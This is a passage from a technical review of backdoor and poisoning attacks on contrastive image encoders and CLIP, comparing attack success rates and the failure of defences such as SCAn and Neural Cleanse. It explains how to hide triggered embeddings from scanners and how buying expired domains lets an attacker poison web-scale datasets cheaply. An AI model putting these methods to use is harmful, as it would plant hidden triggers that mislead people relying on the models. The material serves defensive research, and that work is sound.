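Removing L₂ ruins the attack as well as the encoder, because the downstream classifier no longer recognises the reference image.

Across six combinations of pre-training data and later task, the attack succeeded 95.0% to 99.7% of the time. Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, except on photographs of house numbers, where it rose by 8 to 11 points. On published encoders, the attack succeeded at least 98.9% of the time for Google's SimCLR encoder for ImageNet and at least 99.3% of the time for CLIP's image encoder.

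The most informative experiment changed only the reference image. Jia and colleagues ran the attack with three different photographs of trucks:

| Reference image | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| First truck | 99.7 |
| Second truck | 11.6 |
| Third truck | 0.2 |
| All three together | 99.2 |

The downstream classifier recognised the first truck but misclassified the other two. A tenth of the test images are trucks, so a score of 0.2% means that the trigger stopped the classifier from recognising even those. The trigger had apparently moved the images into another class's region, where the third photograph's embedding lay. Since the trigger, the target class and the form of the loss were the same each time, this is strong evidence that the destination in embedding space determines the label.

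CLIP's zero-shot classifier provides a further check, because its decision boundaries depend only on the text encoder, which the attack does not change. On STL-10, moving the image embeddings was enough to raise the share of triggered images classified as trucks from 10.1% to almost 100%.

The loss is not specific to contrastive learning. It has no negative pairs and does not depend on how the clean encoder learned its embeddings, so an attacker could also apply it to a supervised encoder.

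### Is full control an upper bound?

Chen and colleagues used BadEncoder in 2025 as an "oracle", an upper bound on what poisoning could achieve. These are its success rates, in per cent, beside those of their own poisoning attack, Noisy Alignment:

| Dataset | Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | BadEncoder | 97.1 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 95.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | Noisy Alignment | 84.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 | 64.8 |
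| CIFAR-10 | BadEncoder | 72.2 | 81.8 | 65.1 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy Alignment | 75.9 | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.6 |

Noisy Alignment, the poisoning attack, did better than BadEncoder in four of the eight comparisons, so BadEncoder is not strictly an upper bound. The best attack that controls training must be at least as good as the best poisoning attack, because an attacker who controls training could always train on Noisy Alignment's poisoned images. But BadEncoder is only one of the attacks that control training, and it is evidently not always the best of them.

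BadEncoder's scores on CIFAR-10 are also far below those in the original paper. Chen and colleagues used a smaller trigger (8 by 8 pixels instead of 10 by 10) and a linear classifier instead of a small neural network, but they did not test whether either change explains the difference. On ImageNet-100, BadEncoder is still a useful comparison because it shows that an encoder can have a much stronger backdoor than poisoning produced with SimCLR or BYOL.

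### A separate cluster or a mixed one

In 2024, Tao, Wang and colleagues found in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* that BadEncoder's triggered images form a tight group outside the main cloud of clean images, even though the attack aims directly at an image of the target class. In one encoder, triggered images had an average similarity of 0.99 to one another, compared with 0.27 for clean images. The distance between the triggered and clean groups was more than 14 times that between two random groups of clean images.

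Triggered images can have high cosine similarity to the reference and still lie apart in the embedding space, because cosine similarity ignores vector length. BadEncoder's triggered embeddings had unusually large values in a few dimensions. When Tao and colleagues constrained the length, the distance fell by roughly half but remained large. The loss also pulls every triggered image towards one or a few points, whereas the images of a real class are spread out.

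Their own attack, DRUPE, is designed to hide triggered images within the clean distribution. It changes BadEncoder's approach in three ways:

- The attacker makes 50 altered copies of each reference image, by cropping and changing colours, to approximate the spread of the target class. Each triggered image moves towards the nearest copy.
- One loss term pushes triggered images away from one another.
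- Another term reduces the distance between the triggered and clean distributions, relative to the spread of the clean one. Without that correction, the encoder could reduce the distance by squeezing the clean images together.

Tao and colleagues measured the distance by projecting the embeddings onto many random directions and comparing the two distributions along each. Averaged over nine combinations of pre-training data and later task, the results were:

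| | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Clean accuracy | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Average similarity between clean images | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Average similarity between triggered images | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Distance between triggered and clean images, relative to clean spread | 12.27 | 0.77 |

The two attacks arrange the embeddings very differently but succeed almost equally often, so a high success rate is not evidence that triggered images have mixed with the target class. An attacker who controls the encoder doesn't need to mix them, but doing so has little downside and mainly helps hide the backdoor from scanners that look for a tight cluster.

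DRUPE's figures do not quite establish entanglement with the target class either. They compare triggered images with clean images from all classes, and even a perfect imitation of one class would differ somewhat from that mixture. The neighbour count that Li and colleagues used for CTRL in 2022 would test for entanglement more directly, because it records the classes of the nearby images.

On a traffic-sign task, DRUPE succeeded 99.2% of the time when its three reference images were typical of the target class and 68.2% of the time when all three were outliers. This fits the truck experiment, since an outlier is more likely to lie near or across a decision boundary.

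### When the later task has different classes

In BadEncoder, the attacker chooses a reference image for a particular later task. An attacker who poisons pre-training data usually chooses a class from that data, and the later task may not include that class. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for relying on a match between the pre-training dataset and the later task's dataset.

In 2022, Li and colleagues tested what happens without such a match. They poisoned CIFAR-100 with CTRL, trained a SimCLR encoder on it and trained a classifier for CIFAR-10. The classifier was 55.7% accurate on clean images and 20.5% on triggered ones. The drop in accuracy is used here to measure the attack's effect, instead of the attack success rate, because the two datasets have different classes.

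For a rough idea of how many images the trigger captured, suppose that it sends a share q of them to a single class and leaves the rest unaffected. A tenth of the captured images would be correct by luck, so

$$0.205 = 0.1\,q + 0.557\,(1-q), \qquad q \approx 0.77$$

The trigger would then have captured about three quarters of the images. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that most triggered images did go to a single wrong class.

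The wrong class is often similar to the original target, as buses are to trucks. The area of embedding space where the encoder had put trucks remains after the new classifier is trained. The classifier divides up the whole space, so it has to assign that area to some class, and buses are likely to be nearby. The attacker can still cause errors but no longer controls exactly which ones.

Supervised encoders behave in a similar way, which weakens the support this seems to give for a backdoor that works through geometry. Li and colleagues included a supervised encoder in their 2023 tests, and the accuracy and drop figures below come from those tests. The last column divides the drop by the gap between clean accuracy and the accuracy of guessing (10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100).

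| Pre-training data, then later task | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop with trigger (points) | Share of the gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | Supervised | 46.7 | 32.4 | 88% |
| | SimCLR | 53.3 | 35.2 | 81% |
| | BYOL | 60.7 | 44.3 | 87% |
| | MoCo | 55.7 | 41.4 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | Supervised | 15.1 | 7.9 | 56% |
| | SimCLR | 30.1 | 26.2 | 90% |
| | BYOL | 32.1 | 23.4 | 75% |
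| | MoCo | 28.3 | 23.6 | 86% |

When transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the supervised encoder lost nearly as many points of accuracy as SimCLR, and a larger share of the accuracy it could lose. In the other direction, its drop was much smaller, partly because its clean accuracy was only 15.1% and could not fall far, but this does not explain the whole difference.

The strength of the original attacks may explain some of that difference. With correct labels, the supervised attacks in the same study worked much better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and a weaker backdoor would do less damage later. The table also gives no results for a clean encoder, so it does not show how much of each drop the trigger would cause without poisoning.

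Targeted transfer also occurs in supervised learning, so survival across tasks does not by itself distinguish contrastive backdoors from supervised ones. The Latent Backdoor Attack, an older attack on supervised transfer learning, plants a backdoor in one classifier so that a later classifier built from it inherits the target. Jia and colleagues compared it with BadEncoder, which succeeded more often and did not need the labelled images from the later task that the older attack requires.

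### Freezing the encoder or retraining it

The later user can leave the encoder fixed and train only a classifier, or retrain the whole model. Li and colleagues compared both for CTRL in 2022, using SimCLR and CIFAR-10, and Tao and colleagues did so for DRUPE on STL-10. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Classifier only | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL, trigger as strong as in training | 67.3 | 65.1 |
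| CTRL, trigger twice as strong | 86.3 | 71.7 |
| DRUPE | 96.7 | 48.6 |

Clean accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points in each case. When Wang and colleagues retrained the whole model, their attack lost about as much as DRUPE did.

Retraining on clean images doesn't directly train the model to ignore the trigger, because none of those images contains it. The backdoor weakens as a side effect of changes to the encoder, so how much it weakens probably depends on how far the weights move. Tao and colleagues compare retraining the whole model on the full labelled dataset to training a new model from scratch. In a separate test, they fine-tuned a DRUPE encoder for traffic signs. The attack success rate fell only from 97.2% to 81.2%, and clean accuracy dropped by 5 points.

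In CTRL's case, retraining mainly removed the advantage of a stronger trigger. Doubling the strength added 19 points with a fixed encoder but under 7 with a retrained one. Li and colleagues do not explain this. The retrained encoder may still place moderately triggered images near the target class but place strongly triggered ones elsewhere. Repeating the neighbour count after retraining would test this.

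Retraining is not always an option. Tao and colleagues point out that few users have the resources to retrain very large encoders, and CLIP's zero-shot classifier involves no later training. These experiments don't include a supervised encoder for comparison, so they show how durable the backdoors are, but not whether they are more durable than backdoors in supervised encoders.

### Clustering without a downstream classifier

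Every attack so far needs labels or class sentences to turn embeddings into answers. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) reported an attack on models that group images without either. These models add a small network, called a cluster head, to the encoder to give each image a probability of belonging to each group. Training combines an ordinary contrastive loss on pairs of views with a second loss that encourages the model to assign both views of an image to the same group and to keep the groups distinct.

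Zhou and colleagues gave each class its own patch as a trigger and poisoned 5% to 20% of the training images. At test time, they put the wrong class's patch on each image. Clustering accuracy is the share of images in the group that corresponds to their true class. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it was (in per cent):

| Dataset | Clean model, triggered images | Poisoned model, clean images | Poisoned model, triggered images |
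|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 (ten varied classes) | 89.0 | 88.4 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet-Dogs (15 breeds) | 36.5 | 25.1 | 10.1 |
| STL-10 | 74.5 | 76.5 | 10.4 |

The triggers alone lowered a clean model's accuracy by at most 0.5 points, so poisoning caused nearly all the damage. The attack also worked on three other clustering models, whose accuracy on triggered ImageNet-10 images ranged from 28.8% to 70.9%. A patch 50 pixels wide did more harm than one of 40 or 60 pixels. This fits the theory that a medium-sized patch works best, although three sizes are too few to test it well.

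With ten groups and ten classes, the best one-to-one matching between them always gives an accuracy of at least 10%. Yet on STL-10, accuracy was 9.3% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 8.4% at 20%. Zhou and colleagues therefore probably fixed the matching beforehand, perhaps on clean images. A group that moved as a whole to another class's place would then count as entirely wrong.

This attack comes closer than most to isolating the effect of geometry, since no label can attach a separate cluster of triggered images to a class. However, the cluster head works much like a classifier, with its own decision boundaries. It learns these from the poisoned images, whereas a downstream classifier usually learns from clean ones. The head could therefore learn to associate a patch with a group even if the patch hardly moved images towards that group in the encoder's embedding space. Zhou and colleagues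 acknowledge that their comparison of trigger types does not separate the effects of the two losses.

Zhou and colleagues also used the true classes to decide which images received which patch, although the training process itself has no labels. Lower clustering accuracy shows only that triggered images joined wrong groups, not that they joined the groups associated with their patches.

A more direct test would be to train the encoder on the contrastive loss alone, then group clean images by their embeddings and count how many triggered images fall into the group associated with their patch. Li and colleagues' neighbour count for CTRL is still the nearest equivalent, because it requires no classifier or cluster head.

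## Image-text models and web data

CLIP trains on images paired with captions rather than class labels, but many captions name what the picture shows. CLIP therefore falls between supervised learning and contrastive learning on images alone. If labels are what allow a supervised attacker to attach a trigger to any class, an attacker who can write captions should have nearly the same power, while one who leaves true captions in place should face the same difficulties as an attacker who poisons unlabelled images.

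### How a caption does the work of a label

Let f be CLIP's image encoder and g its text encoder. For an image x_i with caption t_i, in a batch of N pairs, half of CLIP's loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(x_i)\cdot g(t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(x_i)\cdot g(t_j)/\tau}}$$

The other half swaps the roles and picks out the right image for each caption. Compare the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier, in which each class c has a weight vector w_c:

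$$-\log \frac{e^{f(x_i)\cdot w_{y_i}}}{\sum_{c} e^{f(x_i)\cdot w_c}}$$

The two have the same form, with the embeddings of captions in place of the class weights.

If an attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a dog and gives it a caption about basketball, the image and caption become a positive pair, so training pulls their embeddings together. If another caption in the batch describes a dog, training also pushes the triggered image away from that caption. CTRL does not produce this push, because its training data contains no triggered dogs.

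CLIP's zero-shot classifier uses the embeddings of class sentences as its weights. Training on a false caption therefore moves the triggered image's embedding towards a text embedding very close to one of the weights the victim will use. If a triggered dog image has a similarity of 0.30 to the basketball sentence and 0.25 to the dog sentence, the classifier predicts "basketball", even if the image's embedding is far from those of real basketball photographs. So triggered images can form a separate cluster and still be misclassified, as with changed labels in supervised learning.

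A caption differs from a class label because the model can also satisfy a false pair by moving the text towards the image, which leaves the image encoder unchanged, as Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They made this less likely by using many different captions about the target, since moving one group of images is simpler than moving every caption. In their backdoor experiments, the captions came from the training data, where each also accompanied its original picture, and these correct pairs help to hold the text in place.

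### The first backdoor in CLIP

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP from scratch on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of three million captioned images from the web. Their trigger was a checkerboard square in the upper left corner, covering about 0.5% of the image. They added it to randomly chosen images and paired each one with a caption about the target class.

The attack on the zero-shot classifier succeeded about 50% of the time with 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the data. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each poisoning rate, far more than most backdoor experiments use, and found no statistically significant loss of clean accuracy.

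The attack was less reliable against a linear classifier trained on the image embeddings. A model could be vulnerable when used as a zero-shot classifier but not with the linear one, and the paper does not explain why. One possible reason is that the false captions position triggered images relative to text. A linear classifier learns new boundaries from clean images, so triggered images that cluster near the basketball sentence may not fall on the basketball side of those boundaries.

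Carlini and Terzis compare their 0.01% with the roughly 1% that clean-label attacks on supervised learning need, and conclude that multimodal contrastive models require orders of magnitude fewer poisoned examples. The comparison is flawed because clean-label attackers have to keep the correct labels, whereas Carlini and Terzis chose the captions. The percentages also depend heavily on the size of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis shrank theirs to as few as 50,000 pairs, 300 poisoned images (0.6% of the data) had about the same effect on the embeddings as they had among three million. For comparison, 1% of CIFAR-10's training set is 500 images.

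The number of poisoned images seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, at least above some minimum. With only 75 poisoned images, the effect weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million pairs. Larger image encoders were easier to attack. An encoder with one million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with five million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

A patch in a fixed corner, which had failed against SimCLR, worked on CLIP. Poisoning 75 images had a clear effect when the patch was in a fixed corner, but almost none when its position was random. Random positions worked better only above about 300 poisoned images. The fixed patch may work on CLIP because the caption links the patch to the target, so the patch does not have to appear in two crops of the same image.

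### How far the embeddings move

To measure the attack without training thousands of models, Carlini and Terzis compared the embeddings of triggered images with one another. Writing u∗ and v∗ for images u and v with the trigger added, their backdoor z-score is

$$z = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(u_*)\cdot f(v_*)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(u)\cdot f(v)\big]}{\mathrm{SD}\big[f(u)\cdot f(v)\big]}$$

where SD is the standard deviation over pairs of clean images. (Their printed definition divides by the variance, but the reported scores fit only the standard deviation.)

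The trigger moved the embeddings of unrelated images much closer together. Two random clean images typically had a similarity of 0.1, but at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, two triggered images had a similarity of 0.78, about five standard deviations higher.

However, the z-score does not show where the attack moved the triggered images in the embedding space. Carlini and Terzis justify it by showing that the more similar two ordinary images are, the more likely they are to share a class, but that relation may not hold for triggered images. Tao and colleagues found that the embeddings of BadEncoder's triggered images were almost identical to one another but far from those of clean images. The attack success rate was also only about 50% at a similarity of 0.78, so grouping triggered images together did not guarantee that the classifier would give them the target class.

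A better measure for a zero-shot classifier would compare each triggered image's similarity to the target sentence with its similarity to the other class sentences.

### An attack that is not label-free

The 2026 review by Kuniyilh and Machacy uses this attack as its main example of a backdoor that works without labels. The milder version of their claim about geometry comes from their description of it. But their account differs from the original paper in ways that affect the argument:

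- They say that the attacker needs no labels and may leave captions unchanged. In the original attack, every poisoned image has a caption chosen for the target class.
- They list the attack under "Vision", although it depends on pairs of images and text.
- They give its success rate as above 90%. Carlini and Terzis report about 50% for the backdoor at 0.01%.
- They say that poisoned examples are semantically plausible and that standard filtering fails to find them. The captions usually do not match the pictures, and Carlini and Terzis did not test such defences. They argued only that an attacker could get past filters for duplicate images.

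The review's description is partly right, since Carlini and Terzis stress that an attacker on contrastive learning can only try to control an embedding and hope that a later classifier gets it wrong. The attack does work through embeddings, but the caption links the trigger to a class, so the attack isn't evidence that contrastive training alone moves triggered images into a class. That evidence comes from the experiments with unlabelled images.

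### False captions against true ones

A fairer test of the caption's role is to compare attacks that use false captions with attacks that leave true ones in place. False captions are the usual choice. In *CleanCLIP*, a 2023 paper on a defence, the attackers replaced the captions of 1,500 CC3M images in every attack except one, the label-consistent attack. (*CleanCLIP* (2023) is one of several papers that measure their defences mainly against this kind of attacker.)

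Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested attacks with false captions and attacks with unchanged captions on CC3M. They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who trained SimCLR on images poisoned by attacks designed for supervised learning. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the attack with false captions had a 100% success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. The attack with unchanged captions reached 95.0% with seven times as many poisoned images (0.07%). Its success rate was only 19.0% when the image encoder was ViT-B/16, a transformer that reads an image as a grid of small squares.

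An exact comparison isn't possible because the rates differ, and an attack with unchanged captions might do much worse than 95.0% at 0.01%. The drop to 19.0% shows that this kind of attack can depend heavily on the encoder, much as CTRL did on CIFAR-10. An attacker who keeps true captions also has fewer images to use, because the images must already show the target.

The 100% rate for false captions is twice what Carlini and Terzis reported with the same share of poisoned data and the same type of image encoder. One possible reason is the wording of the captions. Huang and colleagues wrote theirs from prompt templates such as "a photo of a", the kind of sentence that the zero-shot classifier later uses for its classes. Carlini and Terzis used ordinary web captions that mentioned the target. If the captions act as labels, those that closely match the classifier's sentences should work better.

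Chen and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison in their 2025 paper on Noisy Alignment. They trained CLIP on 50,000 image-text pairs from CC3M and gave all the poisoned images text about the target class. The attack succeeded 87.1% of the time when the poisoned images showed the target class, so that the text was true, and 100.0% of the time when they showed something else.

Poisoned images make a better attack when they don't show what their text describes. The contrastive loss trains the encoder to match each image with its text, and it can match a triggered photograph of a dog with "a photo of a dog" by using the dog. When the photograph shows a lorry instead, the encoder can't use the lorry in this way, and the trigger is the only thing that the poisoned images have in common. Supervised learning shows the same difference between clean-label attacks and attacks that change the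 labels.

Chen and colleagues also tried false captions on other models, including SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that scores each image-text pair separately instead of comparing it with every other pair in the batch.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, already trained, then fine-tuned on poisoned data | 60.2 | 100.0 |
| SigLIP, already trained, then fine-tuned on poisoned data | 65.1 | 99.0 |
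| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on poisoned data from the start | 16.2 | 93.1 |

The model in the last row could barely recognise clean images but, like Li and colleagues' supervised networks, it learned the trigger more easily than the classes. Chen and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 0.05%, but 250 poisoned images among 50,000 is 0.5%, which is 50 times the rate in Carlini and Terzis's main result.

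They also added images from several image-only attacks to CLIP's training data. Saha and colleagues' simple patch succeeded 99.9% of the time and Noisy Alignment's composites 91.3%, whereas Noisy Alignment did better on image-only encoders trained on ImageNet-100. In CLIP, any triggered image with a suitable caption forms a positive pair of trigger and target, so the composites' careful layout is no longer an advantage.

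Carlini and Terzis confirmed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in the text encoder instead of the image encoder, and *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) studies poisoning through the text in CLIP's training data.

### The birthday cake

Huang and colleagues also found something like a backdoor that nobody appears to have planted. The original CC3M contains 798 nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. The researchers searched for a pattern that would make a released model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, identify other pictures as the cake. The pattern they recovered made the model match 98.92% of ImageNet's test images to the birthday-cake concept.

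Repetition can explain how this might happen. Most captions that mention a cake come with different photographs, so the encoder has to learn what cakes have in common. Here, the same picture and caption form a positive pair hundreds of times, so the encoder can match them by any fixed detail of the picture. The 798 copies make up about 0.027% of CC3M, more than twice the share that Huang and colleagues needed for an attack with false captions. Since the caption here is true, the closest deliberate equivalent is an attack that leaves captions unchanged.

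This explanation is uncertain because Huang and colleagues counted the cakes in CC3M, but the OpenCLIP model was trained on CC12M, a larger dataset of 12 million image-text pairs. For the explanation to hold, CC12M would also have to contain the cakes, or something very like them.

The search could also have created much of the effect. An optimised pattern can fool a model that has no backdoor, as BLTO's triggers did with clean encoders. Huang and colleagues ran a control test, but its searches began from random patterns, while the search for the cake began from a picture of the cake, so a difference between the results could come from the starting point. A stronger test would train the same model without the repeated cakes and run the same search on it.

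If the explanation is correct, an ordinary web dataset can produce a strong shortcut in a model that people use, which makes deliberate attacks more plausible. The finding provides little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed, because Huang and colleagues found the pattern by examining the finished model, whereas a poisoner has to choose a trigger before training. It also complicates the search for attackers, since a strong hidden pattern in a released model does not prove that somebody put it there.

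### Can an attacker get into the training data?

All these experiments assume that poisoned pairs reach the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues investigated whether attackers could get them there.

Many large image-text datasets contain only captions and the web addresses of images. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the dataset's release. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's creators and the people who download it see different images.

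"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a 2022 check of the domains in ten datasets. In CC3M, 1.04% of the images were on expired domains, and in LAION-400M, 0.71% were. Not all of these domains were for sale, but at 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either dataset. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M.

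New datasets had the same weakness. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Collecting the data had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains had expired in that time.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each and recorded the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

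The buyer of a domain cannot edit the captions, which are fixed in the dataset's index, but can look for addresses whose captions already mention the target and replace the images there. The unchanged captions are then false because they describe the old images. The contrastive loss depends on whether the text matches the image, regardless of who wrote the text, so this attacker gets the same advantages as one who writes false captions.

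Carlini and colleagues simulated such an attack by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the data) in their own copy of LAION-400M and training an OpenCLIP model on it. The model gave a particular image the ImageNet class they had chosen in 60% of cases. In a second experiment, they made a safety filter for generated images flag a particular harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

Both experiments targeted particular images, which is much easier than planting a trigger that works on any picture. In Carlini and Terzis's earlier work, three poisoned pairs among three million caused one chosen image to be misclassified 40% of the time, while a backdoor needed 300 poisoned pairs to succeed about 50% of the time. The 2023 study shows that an attacker could have obtained enough images for a backdoor, but it did not measure how well the backdoor would work in a model trained on 400 million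 pairs.

Since then, some of the datasets have become harder to poison in this way. Six of the ten now come with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from each image file's contents. Carlini and colleagues added an option to the most popular download program that checks each file against its hash and discards any that don't match.

The hash check discards a lot of good data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. Most of the rest had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A user who requires matching hashes therefore loses about two thirds of the dataset, which is a reason not to use the check. Hashes also don't protect against an attacker whose pictures were already online when the maintainers computed the hashes. Three large datasets that appeared in 2023,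 after the first version of the study, had no hashes.

### Known cases

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison CC3M or LAION-400M. In CC3M, they found one domain with both a new owner and new images, and it belonged to a company showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million images had changed in some way. They inspected a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and none looked malicious. Their method would not have caught an attacker who published poisoned images before a dataset was first collected.

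An attacker can also publish a model that already contains a backdoor, instead of poisoning a dataset. *BadCLIP++* considers both routes. There appears to be no documented case of a malicious backdoor in a publicly released contrastive encoder. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a backdoored encoder performs normally on clean images and few users have a reason to check further.

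## Tests of defences built for supervised learning

Backdoor defences from supervised learning fail against contrastive attacks for three reasons. Some cannot run without a class label for every training image. Some can run, but depend on a difference between poisoned and clean images that contrastive training hardly produces. Others are applied to the downstream classifier, which does have labels, but depend on the trigger overriding the rest of the image.

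In 2023, Li and colleagues tested defences of each kind, mostly on SimCLR encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, and often also on supervised networks trained on the same images. A defence's detection rate is the share of poisoned images it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. The two rates are equal for a defence that flags images at random, so a detection rate of 20% is useful if the false-positive rate is 1% but worthless if it is also 20%.

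### Defences that need a label for every image

Confusion Training depends entirely on labels. It trains a network on the suspect dataset together with clean images that have random labels. The random labels keep the network from learning the real classes, so any image whose label it can still predict probably contains a trigger. Pan and colleagues found that, of seven older detectors, it had the highest average detection rate on supervised attacks (83.5%), but had to leave it out of their contrastive tests.

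The defences Activation Clustering (2018) and SCAn (the Statistical Contamination Analyzer) also need labels, because they examine one class at a time. Researchers can supply the labels themselves to test whether missing labels are the only problem.

Activation Clustering trains a network on the suspect data, collects the embeddings and splits each class into two clusters. It gives each class a silhouette score, which is high when images lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. The class with the highest score is the suspected target, and its smaller cluster is the suspected poison, on the assumption that the attacker altered less than half of the data.

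Activation Clustering failed even when Li and colleagues gave it the class labels. On a SimCLR encoder attacked with CTRL's frequency pattern, the target class scored lower than some of the clean classes, so a defender would have searched the wrong class. Chen and colleagues got the same result on CIFAR-10 with their own attack, Noisy Alignment. Missing labels therefore only partly explain why the defence fails on contrastive learning. Entanglement could explain the rest, since a class does not separate cleanly into two clusters when its poisoned and clean images overlap.

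Neither paper gives scores for a matching supervised attack, though. Activation Clustering is also unreliable in supervised learning. In Pan and colleagues' tests, it detected from none to 91.2% of the poisoned images, depending on the attack.

SCAn does have a matched comparison. It treats each embedding as the sum of two parts, one typical of the class and one for variation within the class, such as changes in angle or lighting. It estimates the usual variation from clean images, then checks whether each class looks like one group or a mixture of two. Li and colleagues used 1,000 clean images for the first step and tested SCAn on 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean images. The detection rates, in per cent, were:

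| False-positive rate | Frequency pattern, supervised | Frequency pattern, SimCLR | Patch, supervised | Patch, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63.0 | 28.0 | 51.5 | 28.4 |
| 1% | 66.5 | 28.0 | 71.8 | 63.3 |
| 2% | 68.0 | 28.0 | 85.5 | 76.7 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, contrastive training lowered the detection rate by 38.5 percentage points with the frequency pattern but by only 8.5 with the patch. On SimCLR, the detection rates for the two triggers differed by 35.3 points, almost as much as the 38.5-point drop. Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that SCAn was ineffective against CTRL and attributed this to entanglement. That explanation may be right for CTRL, but it does not apply to every contrastive attack. The patch attack on SimCLR was also much weaker than CTRL, so its poisoned images may have mixed less thoroughly with the target class.

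SCAn can also identify the target class while missing most of the poisoned images. Chen and colleagues tested it against Noisy Alignment on MoCo v2 and SimSiam. On CIFAR-10, it identified the right class every time, but flagged only 11.5% of the poisoned images with MoCo v2 and 28.7% with SimSiam. A defender who knows the class can inspect or discard every image in it. On ImageNet-100, however, SCAn never identified the right class.

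### Defences that lose their signal

Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on supervised networks fitting poisoned images earlier than clean ones, and it doesn't need to sort images by class. Early in training, whenever an image's loss falls below a threshold, the method pushes the loss back up. It then isolates the images with the lowest loss and trains the network to unlearn them.

Li and colleagues adapted the method to contrastive learning by setting the threshold at the same point in the total fall of the loss. The isolation rate is the share of the dataset that the defence sets aside. The detection rates, in per cent, were:

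| Isolation rate | Frequency pattern, supervised | Frequency pattern, SimCLR | Patch, supervised | Patch, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8 | 2.4 | 93.6 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 99.4 | 39.6 | 99.6 | 24.3 |
| 10% | 99.8 | 56.0 | 99.8 | 32.2 |
| 20% | 99.8 | 63.6 | 99.8 | 43.6 |

Both triggers give the same result, which makes this the clearest case of a defence that fails because of the training method. This result also agrees with the study's loss curves.

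The contrastive loss still gives some indication of which images are poisoned. With the frequency pattern, the method found 39.6% of the poisoned images by isolating 5% of all images, whereas a random 5% would contain about 5% of them. Li and colleagues attribute the rise in detection mainly to the low poisoning rate, but a low rate would not lift detection so far above chance. Poisoned images apparently tend to have a fairly low contrastive loss, though not the lowest. This is of limited use to a defender, who would have to set aside 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to catch 63.6% of the 500 poisoned ones.

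Fine-Pruning removes the neurons with the lowest average activation on clean images, on the assumption that a backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on those images. Li and colleagues applied it to the layer just before the classifier, with the frequency pattern as the trigger. In the supervised network, removing about 240 neurons reduced the attack success rate to zero with an acceptable loss of clean accuracy. In the contrastive encoders, attack success and clean accuracy fell together, and stopping the attack required removing almost every neuron.

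We would expect this if triggered images activate the same neurons as ordinary target-class images. However, the supervised backdoor was much weaker than the SimCLR one before pruning, so pruning had less to remove. Li and colleagues do not report a Fine-Pruning test with the patch.

### Waiting for the downstream classifier

Neural Cleanse checks the encoder and the trained downstream classifier together. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean images from all the other classes to that class. A backdoor should provide a shortcut to the attacker's target class, so that class should need an unusually small pattern. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual the pattern's size is with an anomaly index, and flags a backdoor when the index is above 2.

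| Trigger | Anomaly index, supervised | Anomaly index, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency pattern | 1.47 ± 0.54 | 0.72 ± 0.38 |
| Patch | 4.57 ± 1.28 | 1.09 ± 0.49 |

Li and colleagues write that Neural Cleanse detects the supervised attacks, but the frequency pattern's average score is below the detection threshold in supervised learning too. The 0.72 for SimCLR is therefore poor evidence about contrastive learning. Neural Cleanse looks for small patterns, and this trigger covers the whole image. In 2022, Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in supervised networks. After they used Neural Cleanse to find and remove backdoors on CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded 2.3% of the time, but WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly, still succeeded 98.5% of the time. Blended also covers the image, but its success rate fell to 5.7%, so some triggers of this kind are easier to remove.

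The patch comparison suggests that the training method affects detection. Both models were trained on the same poisoned images, yet Neural Cleanse easily detected the supervised backdoor and missed the contrastive one. Li and colleagues suggest that strong augmentation makes it hard to reconstruct a stable trigger. They did not test this, which they could have done by training the supervised network with the same augmentations.

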